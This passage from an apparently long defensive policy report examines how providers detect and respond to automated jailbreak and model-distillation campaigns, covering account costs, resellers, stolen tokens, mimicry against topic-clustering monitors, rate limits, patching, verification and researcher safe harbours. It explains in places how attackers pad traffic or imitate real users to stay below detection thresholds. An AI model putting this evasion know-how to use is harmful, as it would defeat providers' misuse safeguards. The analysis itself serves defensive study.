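The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose a phone number costs $0.50 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another $0.10. Then 20,000 accounts cost $4,000 if five share each phone number, compared with $12,000 if each account has its own. Using published but fairly old prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates based on one phone number per account were 1.6 to 4.3 times too high.

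However, reusing phone numbers to save money makes accounts easier to link. Maleki and colleagues cite earlier research on Google accounts, which found that 58% of abusive accounts used a phone number shared by at least five accounts.

Identity checks cost far more to defeat than phone confirmations. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Qian doesn't give a price for recruiting people to pass these checks, but mentions that black-market sellers offered iris scans for Worldcoin, which verifies people by their eyes, for under $30. At $30 each, 20,000 identities would cost $600,000, over a hundred times as much as the phone confirmations. The comparison is loose because the checks differ and Anthropic applies its check only to some users.

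### Resold and stolen access

Many attackers don't need to open accounts themselves. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that pools accounts with free promotional credits and charges 5% to 15% of the official price. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* reports shared access to ChatGPT Plus for $6.99 a month. Both companies have an interest in the problem because they sell security services, but the prices come from advertisements by the people selling access.

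A reseller of model access may quietly send requests to a cheaper model than the one advertised, so an attacker could spend weeks finding a jailbreak for the wrong model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with almost 84% for the official service. Sellers of accounts also cheat. Okta contacted one who asked $40 for an AI video service account, and the offer was a scam.

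Moving between accounts can also make each query more expensive. Providers offer large discounts when a customer repeatedly sends the same long context, because they can store the work the model has done on it. Qian notes that resellers often lose this discount when they switch accounts, so their customers pay full price for the same text again.

Software for spreading requests across accounts is easy to find. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 513 open-source projects, 93% of them created in 2026, that turn free chatbots and coding assistants into services other programs can use. Of the 1,588 routes they traced from the projects to a model, 304 (19.1%) could choose or rotate between accounts. Most routes also reproduced the requests that a provider's own web page or app sends, so prompts that seem to come from a chat page may come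 from a script. The projects are meant to provide free access rather than to jailbreak models, but an attacker could reuse them.

Some accounts are stolen. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports 164 unexpired login tokens for Anthropic's services in data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers. Some of the tokens may no longer have worked. The data was released for free in August 2026. A stolen account has its owner's real history, which makes it better cover than a new account.

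### Paying for bans

An attacker also has to replace banned accounts. If a search draws many flags, the replacements can cost more than the initial set of accounts. Suppose a classifier flags one query in ten and the provider bans an account after three flags. Each account lasts for about 30 queries, so a search of 250,000 queries uses up more than 8,000 accounts. Replacing them costs about $2,200 at $0.26 each, or $250,000 at $30 each.

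These totals are illustrative, but they show that the price of a long search depends heavily on how many flags it draws and how hard it is to open another account. Qian writes that when a provider bans a reseller's account, suppliers can set up a new route within hours.

### Sequence

The sequence of prompts in a search is the hardest signal to disguise because the program works by comparing similar prompts. If two prompts differ in one sentence and only one of them passes, the attacker can tell that the sentence mattered. An attacker who makes the prompts less alike should expect to learn less from each query, because it is much less clear which change to keep.

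In tests by Sabolić and colleagues, attackers who adapted to clustering monitors, which group prompts by meaning, succeeded on up to 100% of requests, though the defender had no account data.

### Khilar's test of mimicry

The closest measurement of how much mimicry burdens an attacker concerns distillation rather than jailbreaking. Khilar, an independent researcher, studied a provider that can't link accounts through payments or network data and has to rely on the prompts they send. The attacker controls 50 accounts, each about as busy as a typical user's, which together send about 1,640 prompts a week.

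The innocent prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and Khilar treated each network address as one account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze them and ran them once on messages from 17 later weeks. The results from those later weeks are more trustworthy because they couldn't influence the design.

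The detectors first compare each account's topics with traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a subject that is always popular doesn't look unusual. They then look for a group of accounts whose topics differ from normal in a similar way, and score that group. A score above a threshold learned from earlier weeks raises an alarm.

### The most coordinated innocent group

Innocent users also form groups, such as a class with the same homework, so an attack campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated innocent group that week.

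Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. It is the score that the highest-scoring innocent group stays below in all but a small, chosen share of weeks. Suppose that group scores less than 8 in 99 weeks out of 100, and the provider accepts a false alarm in the remaining week. A campaign that scores 7 then escapes detection, even if most innocent groups score only 2.

The same reasoning explains why a provider can't detect perfect imitation from prompts alone. If a campaign exactly matches the behaviour of an innocent group, then:

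share of campaigns detected ≤ α/π

Here α is the share of innocent weeks in which the provider accepts a false alarm, and π is the share of weeks in which the matching innocent group appears. A detector can't tell a week with the campaign from a week with that group, so it flags both at the same rate. Suppose the group appears in 20 weeks out of 100 and the provider accepts one false alarm in those 100 weeks. Even if that alarm falls in a week with the group, the detector flags only one of the group's 20 weeks, so it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. If a matching group appears every week, the limit is 1%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

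Most imitation isn't perfect, and a small difference gives the provider a chance to collect evidence over time. Under the best possible test, the average wait is roughly:

weeks to detection ≈ ln(1/α)/D

D measures how much evidence one week of traffic provides. With α at 1%, detection takes about 4.6 weeks if D is 1, and about 46 weeks if D is 0.1. Better mimicry lowers D and so delays detection, which may be all an attacker needs.

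### The square-root limit

The attacker's best disguise is to send real users' prompts, but with slightly more of the useful kind. Khilar calculated how many extra useful queries this could hide from an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch:

extra useful queries ≈ √(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

In this formula, n is the total number of queries and p is the share of ordinary prompts that would be useful to the attacker anyway. In WildChat, 1.48% of prompts were in the area of maths that Khilar's attacker wanted. Over 12 weeks, the 50 accounts send 19,680 queries. If ordinary users had sent that many, about 291 would have been useful to the attacker, who can add only about 51 more.

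The number of extra useful queries grows with the square root of the total, so an attacker who sends four times as many queries gets only twice as many extra useful ones. Each useful query therefore needs more cover as the attack goes on.

An attacker can more easily fool a monitor that has no specific accounts to watch, because some of the attacker's accounts can pass as ordinary users who like maths. But such users were rare in WildChat. Khilar estimates that even among 100,000 accounts, an attacker could add only about 14 such accounts over 12 weeks before a good monitor detected the increase.

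### What the detectors caught

The table gives the share of the 17 later weeks in which Khilar's three main detectors caught each campaign, with the most robust detector shown separately.

| Campaign | Most robust detector | Other two detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive: prompts straight from a maths dataset | 100% | 86–100% |
| Padded: half the prompts are natural messages | 50–96% | 0% |
| Least detectable: real users' prompts with extra maths | 0–4% | 0% |

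The ranges cover different test settings. The detectors raised false alarms in up to about 2.5% of innocent weeks. In the earlier development weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns.

Padding makes each account look less unusual, but the accounts still differ from normal in the same direction. The most robust detector compares only the direction of the difference, not its size, so it can still recognise many padded campaigns.

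Khilar then measured what the attacker would gain by using each campaign's answers to train a small model that was poor at maths. After 3,000 queries, the naive campaign's answers had raised the model's score on school maths problems by 10.4 percentage points. Padding reduced this gain by 2.8 points, because the model learned no maths from the natural messages.

Campaigns that escaped every detector achieved at most 42% of the naive campaign's gain. The most successful of them raised the score by 4.4 points, using maths problems that a language model had rewritten in users' style. The attacker could send only the rewrites that closely matched real prompts, which left the equivalent of 151 different ones. The least detectable campaign in the table raised the score by 2.2 points.

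These gains are uncertain. The test had 400 problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 correct answers, and Khilar trained each model only twice. Disguising the prompts also didn't reduce the gain when the small model already had the skill. One such model gained 9.8 points from its first 100 maths prompts and nothing more from the next 800, and natural-looking prompts worked just as well.

### Why a real provider would do worse

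In the main tests, the attacker controlled 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%, so the high detection rates can't be extrapolated to a large provider.

The first detector also flagged innocent evaluation. When Khilar simulated a team testing a model on maths problems from three or ten accounts, the detector raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of the development weeks and 87% to 88% of the later ones. The detectors find groups that have moved towards the same topic, but they can't distinguish copying a model from evaluating it.

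Thresholds learned from past traffic are also vulnerable if that traffic already includes an unnoticed campaign. In one test of this, the most robust detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%.

The method may be more useful after a provider has found some of a campaign's accounts another way. Given 30% of the accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. But this test used the campaign's true size and an ideal threshold, neither of which a provider would have.

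The study has a single author, uses consumer chat rather than API traffic, and doesn't test timing. Khilar did publish every prediction made before the experiments, including the 74 out of 184 that were wrong.

### From copying to jailbreaking

Khilar studied extraction, and the results don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because copying a model takes thousands of useful answers while a jailbreak search may need only one success. A limit of about 51 hidden queries would rule out a search that takes 250,000, but it would allow a ten-turn attack by a reasoning model or an average successful PAIR attack on GPT-4, which took 23.7 queries.

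The limit also depends on how often innocent users send similar prompts. Maths questions are common, but requests that resemble attempts to get weapon instructions are rare. If only one ordinary prompt in 10,000 looked like part of an attacker's search, the same calculation would allow no more than a handful of extra queries over 12 weeks. A campaign seeking weapon instructions would therefore be harder to hide among innocent users than Khilar's maths campaign was, provided the monitor could recognise the relevant prompts.

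Padding uses up messages without advancing the attack, whether the attacker is copying a model or searching for a jailbreak. A harmless message about recipes doesn't help train a copied model in maths, and it doesn't show the attacker which wording will get a jailbreak past a safety classifier.

### Does the cost matter?

Fluent wording and phone confirmations are cheap, perfect imitation can't be detected from prompts alone, and attackers have successfully adapted to clustering monitors, so someone could reasonably conclude that mimicry defeats detection. Automation may also make a disguise easier to repair after it fails. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware each time a security product detected it, and concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". However, that case involved malware rather than prompts, and the group could check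 whether a security product recognised its files. An attacker who can't tell which signal led to a ban would find it harder to repair the disguise.

The opposing view is that attackers can often avoid detection by mimicking humans, but they give up time, money or results to do so. Khilar's undetected campaigns lost at least 58% of the naive gain. An attacker who saves on one signal may also have to spend more on another. Shared phone numbers are cheaper, but they link accounts. Slower accounts look more human, but the attacker needs more of them.

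The evidence suggests that making a script look human mainly burdens people who run long searches from few accounts. A search that needs 2,500 account-days is impractical for one person with a few accounts but easy for a network of 20,000. A provider can make the search more expensive for the network by making accounts harder to replace, since a search that uses up thousands of accounts at $30 each is a serious expense. The provider can do little, however, about an attack that needs only 20 prompts.

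The cost of making a script look human may also change which attacks people choose. If long searches on a hosted model become expensive, attackers have more reason to search elsewhere or put a person in charge.

### Attacks that avoid the tax

An attacker who searches offline, on a model they run themselves, has no traffic to disguise. They pay for computing instead and risk that the finished jailbreak won't work on the provider's model. Sabolić and colleagues note that attacks developed on one system often work on another, including on safety classifiers. But successful transfer is far from certain, as the failed transfers to GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests showed.

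A person can also lead the attack, with an attacker model suggesting each prompt based on the last reply. The person decides what to send and pastes it into the chat page, so the pauses, working hours and volume are human. At 80 prompts an hour, the pace of Anthropic's invited testers, PAIR's limit of 90 prompts would take little more than an hour. A search of 250,000 prompts would take 3,125 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, so this approach is practical only for short attacks.

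Machine-written wording would be the main sign of automation in such a session, and it is a weak one. The person could still set off a stateful monitor by sending several versions of one request.

Resellers don't have to imitate users either, because they forward real users' prompts. Khilar cites a relay in Anthropic's September report that passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, but expects that a monitor with access only to the prompts may be unable to detect one if each account's traffic matches an ordinary user's. A relay that mixes several customers' conversations in one account might still be detectable, because the account would switch between unrelated tasks more often than one person does.

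## How should a provider's response change when the attacker is a program?

A provider that suspects an attack has to respond before it knows for certain whether a person or a program is sending the prompts. The difference matters because an automated search depends on cheap attempts and quick feedback. UK AISI says its 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330, or a twentieth of a cent each. Anything that makes attempts slower, more expensive or less informative weakens the search.

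People can react to a provider's response in ways that a script can't. A curious student may stop after a warning, and a skilled jailbreaker may agree to report weaknesses for a reward. Every attack program has a human operator, but that person may not be watching when the warning arrives.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then:

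chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A script that sends a prompt every two seconds makes 1,000 attempts in about 33 minutes. A person who sends 80 an hour needs twelve and a half hours, and has about an 8% chance of at least one success after the first hour.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that blocks one wording will probably block a similar one too. Some requests may never get through. If half of all requests have a 0.2% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 0.1%. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeeds is only 43%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

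An attacker who gets feedback can learn from failed attempts and improve the odds of later ones. UK AISI found that random search, unlike its own feedback-driven method, failed completely even against basic classifiers. Withholding useful feedback may therefore protect a model better than limiting the number of attempts.

In a test reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, red-teamers made 198,000 attempts against an improved set of classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability, a measured success rate of about 0.0005%. At that rate, the formula gives 1,000 attempts a 0.5% chance of success and 660,000 attempts a 96% chance. Both figures are very rough, because a rate based on one success could easily be several times too high or too low, and the red-teamers presumably learned as they went.

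### Whom each response hurts

Every response also affects innocent users, and often different ones.

| Response | Effect on a program | Effect on a person probing by hand | Innocent users most at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit | Slows a search from few accounts | Little | Owners of coding agents and overnight jobs |
| Delayed or vaguer refusal | Weakens feedback | Makes the reason harder to guess | People rewording a legitimate question |
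| Stricter threshold after repeated flags | Lowers the chance per attempt | The same | Security and medical staff |
| Suspension | Stops the account until the attacker replaces it | Costs the person an account they may value | Anyone wrongly flagged |
| Identity check | Raises the price of replacement accounts | Removes anonymity | People without accepted documents |
| Human review | Can establish the purpose, but slowly | Can separate curiosity from intent | People whose private conversations staff read |
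| Sharing indicators with other companies | Makes it harder to move the search elsewhere | The same | People whom one company wrongly accused |
| Patching the technique | Blocks the finished jailbreak, but the search can restart | Forces the person to find a new idea | People whose requests resemble the jailbreak |

A rate limit disrupts legitimate users less if it counts only flagged prompts. A limit of 20 flagged prompts a day would not affect almost any invoice-processing software, but a single account would need 50 days to make 1,000 flagged attempts. The limit would barely slow a network of 20,000 accounts, which could still make 400,000 flagged attempts a day.

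Delays work best against a search in which each query depends on the previous result. An extra ten seconds per reply adds 29 days to a sequence of 250,000 queries, but only 13 minutes to a person's 80 prompts. If the program can run 30 independent searches in parallel, the added time falls to about a day.

Vaguer refusals make customer service worse. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard GPT-5.5 model answered one blocked security request in May 2026 with a notice that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk. The notice also suggested rephrasing and explained how to get authorisation. When a classifier blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic told the user and passed the request to an older model. Such notices help legitimate engineers, but they also let an attack program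 identify which variants failed. A provider could keep clear notices for most users and give vaguer ones to accounts that send long runs of flagged near-copies.

A provider can also respond to weak evidence by examining the exchange more closely instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's newer classifier system, a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Users never notice the first check's false alarms, so many of them are acceptable. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than the original version's. Signs of automation could trigger the stronger classifier in the same way, without penalizing the account.

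Human review is too slow for every flag. At ten minutes per account, one reviewer would need about 210 working days for the 10,094 accounts flagged in the earlier base-rate example. But for a large automated search, a reviewer can read a sample from one cluster instead of thousands of near-copies.

After the distillation campaigns of early 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because attackers had most often used those routes to open fraudulent accounts. Legitimate students, researchers and small companies now face stricter checks as a result. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. If these include payment details or network addresses, sharing them can spread a mistaken accusation from one company to several. Sharing the text of a jailbreak carries less of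 this risk because it reveals little about anyone.

### Patching the technique

A patch for an attack technique works against everyone who uses it, whether they type the prompts or run a script. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers expect some jailbreaks to succeed and concentrate on blocking each new type quickly. They tested five ways of adapting a model's defences to six attack methods, including PAIR. For each method, a language model turned the observed example into 1,000 variants aimed at different harmful requests.

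The best defence was to retrain a safety classifier on these variants and on ordinary prompts. With just one example of each method, this cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of the same methods. Most of the benefit came from the variants. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier was trained with only the original examples, and 1.3% when it also had the full set of variants.

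Later systems have brought the idea closer to routine use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports tests in which a classifier needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, while the older LlamaGuard needed four. Adapting to more complex attacks took longer, and the best performance against them was often lower.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system gives extra weight to the kind of mistake the current classifier makes. When the threat is a new harmful topic, the harmless examples cover the same topic, such as advice on avoiding gambling, so the classifier can't just block the whole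 topic. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

Even this is slow compared with a program, which can make 28,800 to 43,200 attempts during the update at one query every two seconds. The patch mainly stops people from reusing the jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid patching is inadequate when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage, and that it depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak in time.

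Patching should hinder human attackers more than programs in one respect, because a person whose idea stops working needs a new one, while a program can run the same search again on the patched classifier. UK AISI describes its attack as a general search method that one patch wouldn't stop. So when a program finds a jailbreak, the provider has to stop the search as well as block the jailbreak.

A hurried patch can disrupt innocent users' work. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The researchers got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1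 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

### Why automation shouldn't decide the case

Anthropic's account of that episode leaves out whether the Amazon researchers typed their prompts or used a program. The government was concerned with what the model could do, and the same patch would have blocked the technique either way. Human attackers can also be at least as dangerous as programs, since experts broke defences that had withstood single-turn automated attacks.

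Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that rates the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic says the level depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Whether a program found the jailbreak isn't a criterion. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three criteria.

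Automation does change how much effort a jailbreak takes, though. In Anthropic's outline, a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores lower than one that works on the first or second try. That makes sense when a person has to do the retrying. But a script can make 1,000 retries for about 50 cents at UK AISI's cost per query, so a jailbreak that is tedious by hand may be easy with software.

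A review of banned accounts gives further reason not to judge an attacker by the type of traffic. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company chose cases with enough detail to analyse, so they may not be typical. The attackers' level of risk didn't correlate with whether they used the chat page, the API or Claude Code. The number of hacking techniques they used was also a poor guide, since the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

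However, the same review found that higher-risk attackers tended to build software that let the model carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. GTG-1002, the espionage group described earlier, used 30 techniques, comparable to many medium-risk attackers, but received the maximum risk score of 100. A provider therefore learns more from how much of a harmful operation the model runs by itself than from whether a script sent the prompts. The risk scores are Anthropic's own, and if autonomy raises the score, part of this pattern results from the scoring method.

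When a provider acts on signs of automation, attackers also learn which signs it can detect. If accounts lose access whenever they send more than 40 prompts in a minute, attackers soon learn to send 40 or fewer. The provider can hide the reason by waiting before it closes the accounts, but it has to block dangerous replies in the meantime.

Despite these objections, knowing that an attack is automated helps a reviewer decide which case to look at first. Suppose a person and a program are seeking the same dangerous answer, and each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. A person who makes 30 attempts in a day has a 0.3% chance of succeeding that day, while a program that makes 3,000 has a 26% chance. A reviewer with time for only one case should investigate the program. If the person were asking for something far more dangerous, the person's case could come first.

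Knowing whether an attack is automated also helps the provider choose a remedy. A warning might end a curious person's experiment, but a search across hundreds of accounts requires the provider to link the accounts and limit the feedback they receive. A mistaken guess about automation does little harm if it only changes the order of review or triggers a stronger classifier, but it does much more if the provider bans people because of it.

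### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and reported 1.45 million bans for the second half. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

These totals include every kind of ban, so they don't measure attacks, automated or otherwise. The reasons Anthropic lists for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, account creation from an unsupported location and violations of its terms of service. Running a script isn't listed as a separate reason. The totals also leave out warnings, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning is enough.

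Appeals rose from 52,000 to 398,000 between the two most recent periods, and successful appeals rose from 1,700 to 42,000. The share that succeeded increased from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, corrected more of them, or received more appeals from people with a good case.

If the 42,000 successful appeals all concerned bans from the same half-year, Anthropic reversed about 1 ban in 270. The share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because some wrongly banned people don't appeal. Large networks of fraudulent accounts also complicate the figure, since their owners have little reason to appeal each ban. Separate counts for hacking, weapons, unsupported locations and coordinated accounts would be far more useful for judging how well detection works.

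### Verified access

Identity checks can also give people more access. OpenAI has begun to put less emphasis on restricting what its models can do and more on checking who uses them, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes. By May 2026 it had three levels of access for security work:

| Access | Asked to demonstrate a published software flaw | Asked to run the demonstration on a live system |
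| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GPT-5.5 | Refuses | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 for verified defenders | Complies | Refuses |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group | Not shown | Complies |

OpenAI also requires the smaller group to accept stronger verification and tighter account controls. Individuals with the most permissive access must use sign-in methods that resist phishing, which is sensible because anyone who stole such an account would also get its permissions.

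Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, now with three tiers. Companies can apply for any tier, while people on individual plans can apply only for Defense Access. Unverified users can still check their own code for vulnerabilities and fix known problems, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware. Biologists can apply through a separate life sciences programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which some customers may dislike.

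Verification makes automated traffic easier to interpret. A thousand requests to test a bank's servers look alarming from a new account but may be normal from a verified company that the bank has hired. But verification programmes are mainly for people who use a model to test other systems. People who want to attack the model's own safeguards generally need a different kind of permission.

### Rewards for reporting jailbreaks

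A bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, can turn an attacker into a source of information. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that participants must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and can't tell anyone else about a jailbreak without the company's consent. That could stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

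Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

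Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the findings once Anthropic has agreed the timing. It doesn't pay, so it may attract researchers more than people who could sell a jailbreak elsewhere. Reports can also go through FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026. It sends them to CERT/CC, an organisation that has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988.

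### Researchers who use automation

An academic study of automated attacks might send thousands of harmful requests from one account overnight. If the provider judged accounts by traffic alone, that account would be among the first to lose access.

Two of the researchers behind PAIR, Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), which proposes two protections for good-faith research. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for testing and disclosure. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. The second matters more to someone running an automated attack, because a ban can end the study even if nobody threatens legal action.

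The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for protection, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, although the scope of that protection remained somewhat unclear.

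It is hard to recognise genuine researchers without creating a loophole for criminals. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers, give them traceable access keys, and be responsible for any misuse of those keys. The provider could exempt the keys from automatic bans while still monitoring them. This could fail if providers chose only friendly organisations as partners, so the proposal also includes a transparent appeals process for people who lose access.

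In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim. CyberScoop compares it to a US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues wanted both legal and technical protection for researchers. The safe harbour mainly provides the legal kind, since the announcement includes no promise to protect researchers' accounts from automatic enforcement.

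Appeals have become more visible since 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found no evidence of an appeals process at Anthropic. The company now has an appeals form and publishes the number of successful appeals. But researchers can appeal only after their work has been interrupted, which may already have ruined an experiment that had to run continuously on one version of a model. Registering the study beforehand is better for both the researcher and the provider.

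### A triage table

The table below illustrates one way to combine the severity of the content with confidence that a program is sending it. It isn't any company's policy, and it assumes the sender hasn't registered the work with the provider.

| Content | Little sign of a program | Some signs of a program | Strong evidence of a program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor, such as making a chatbot swear | Refuse as usual | Refuse as usual | Apply ordinary volume limits |
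| Dual use, such as testing a known software flaw | Explain the refusal and offer verification | Use a stronger classifier and ask about the work | Limit flagged requests, ask for proof of authorisation, then review |
| Severe, such as seeking instructions for a weapon | Block, with human review the same day | Block, review the same day and look for linked accounts | Block, pause the account at once, review within hours and look for linked accounts |

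A programmer's coding agent might send 40 flagged requests in ten minutes while trying to reproduce a published flaw. The evidence of automation is strong, but the content is dual use. The provider would limit the flagged requests, let the agent continue its other work, and ask whether the programmer has permission to test the system. If the programmer's company had already completed verification for this kind of work, the provider would have no reason to intervene.

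A person who types six requests for help with a dangerous pathogen belongs in the bottom row, even though nothing suggests that a program is involved. The provider blocks the answers, and a reviewer reads the conversation that day. The reviewer may close the account based on the content alone.

A program using a university's registered key might send 5,000 prompts overnight in search of weapon instructions. The provider would still block dangerous answers but leave the key active, and would contact the university if the traffic departed from the agreed study. It would immediately pause an unregistered account with the same traffic. If the account's owner is a genuine researcher, they may lose a day's work. Leaving the account open for that day would allow another 43,200 attempts at one every two seconds. If each independent attempt had only a 0.001% chance of success, the chance of at least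 one success would be about 35%.
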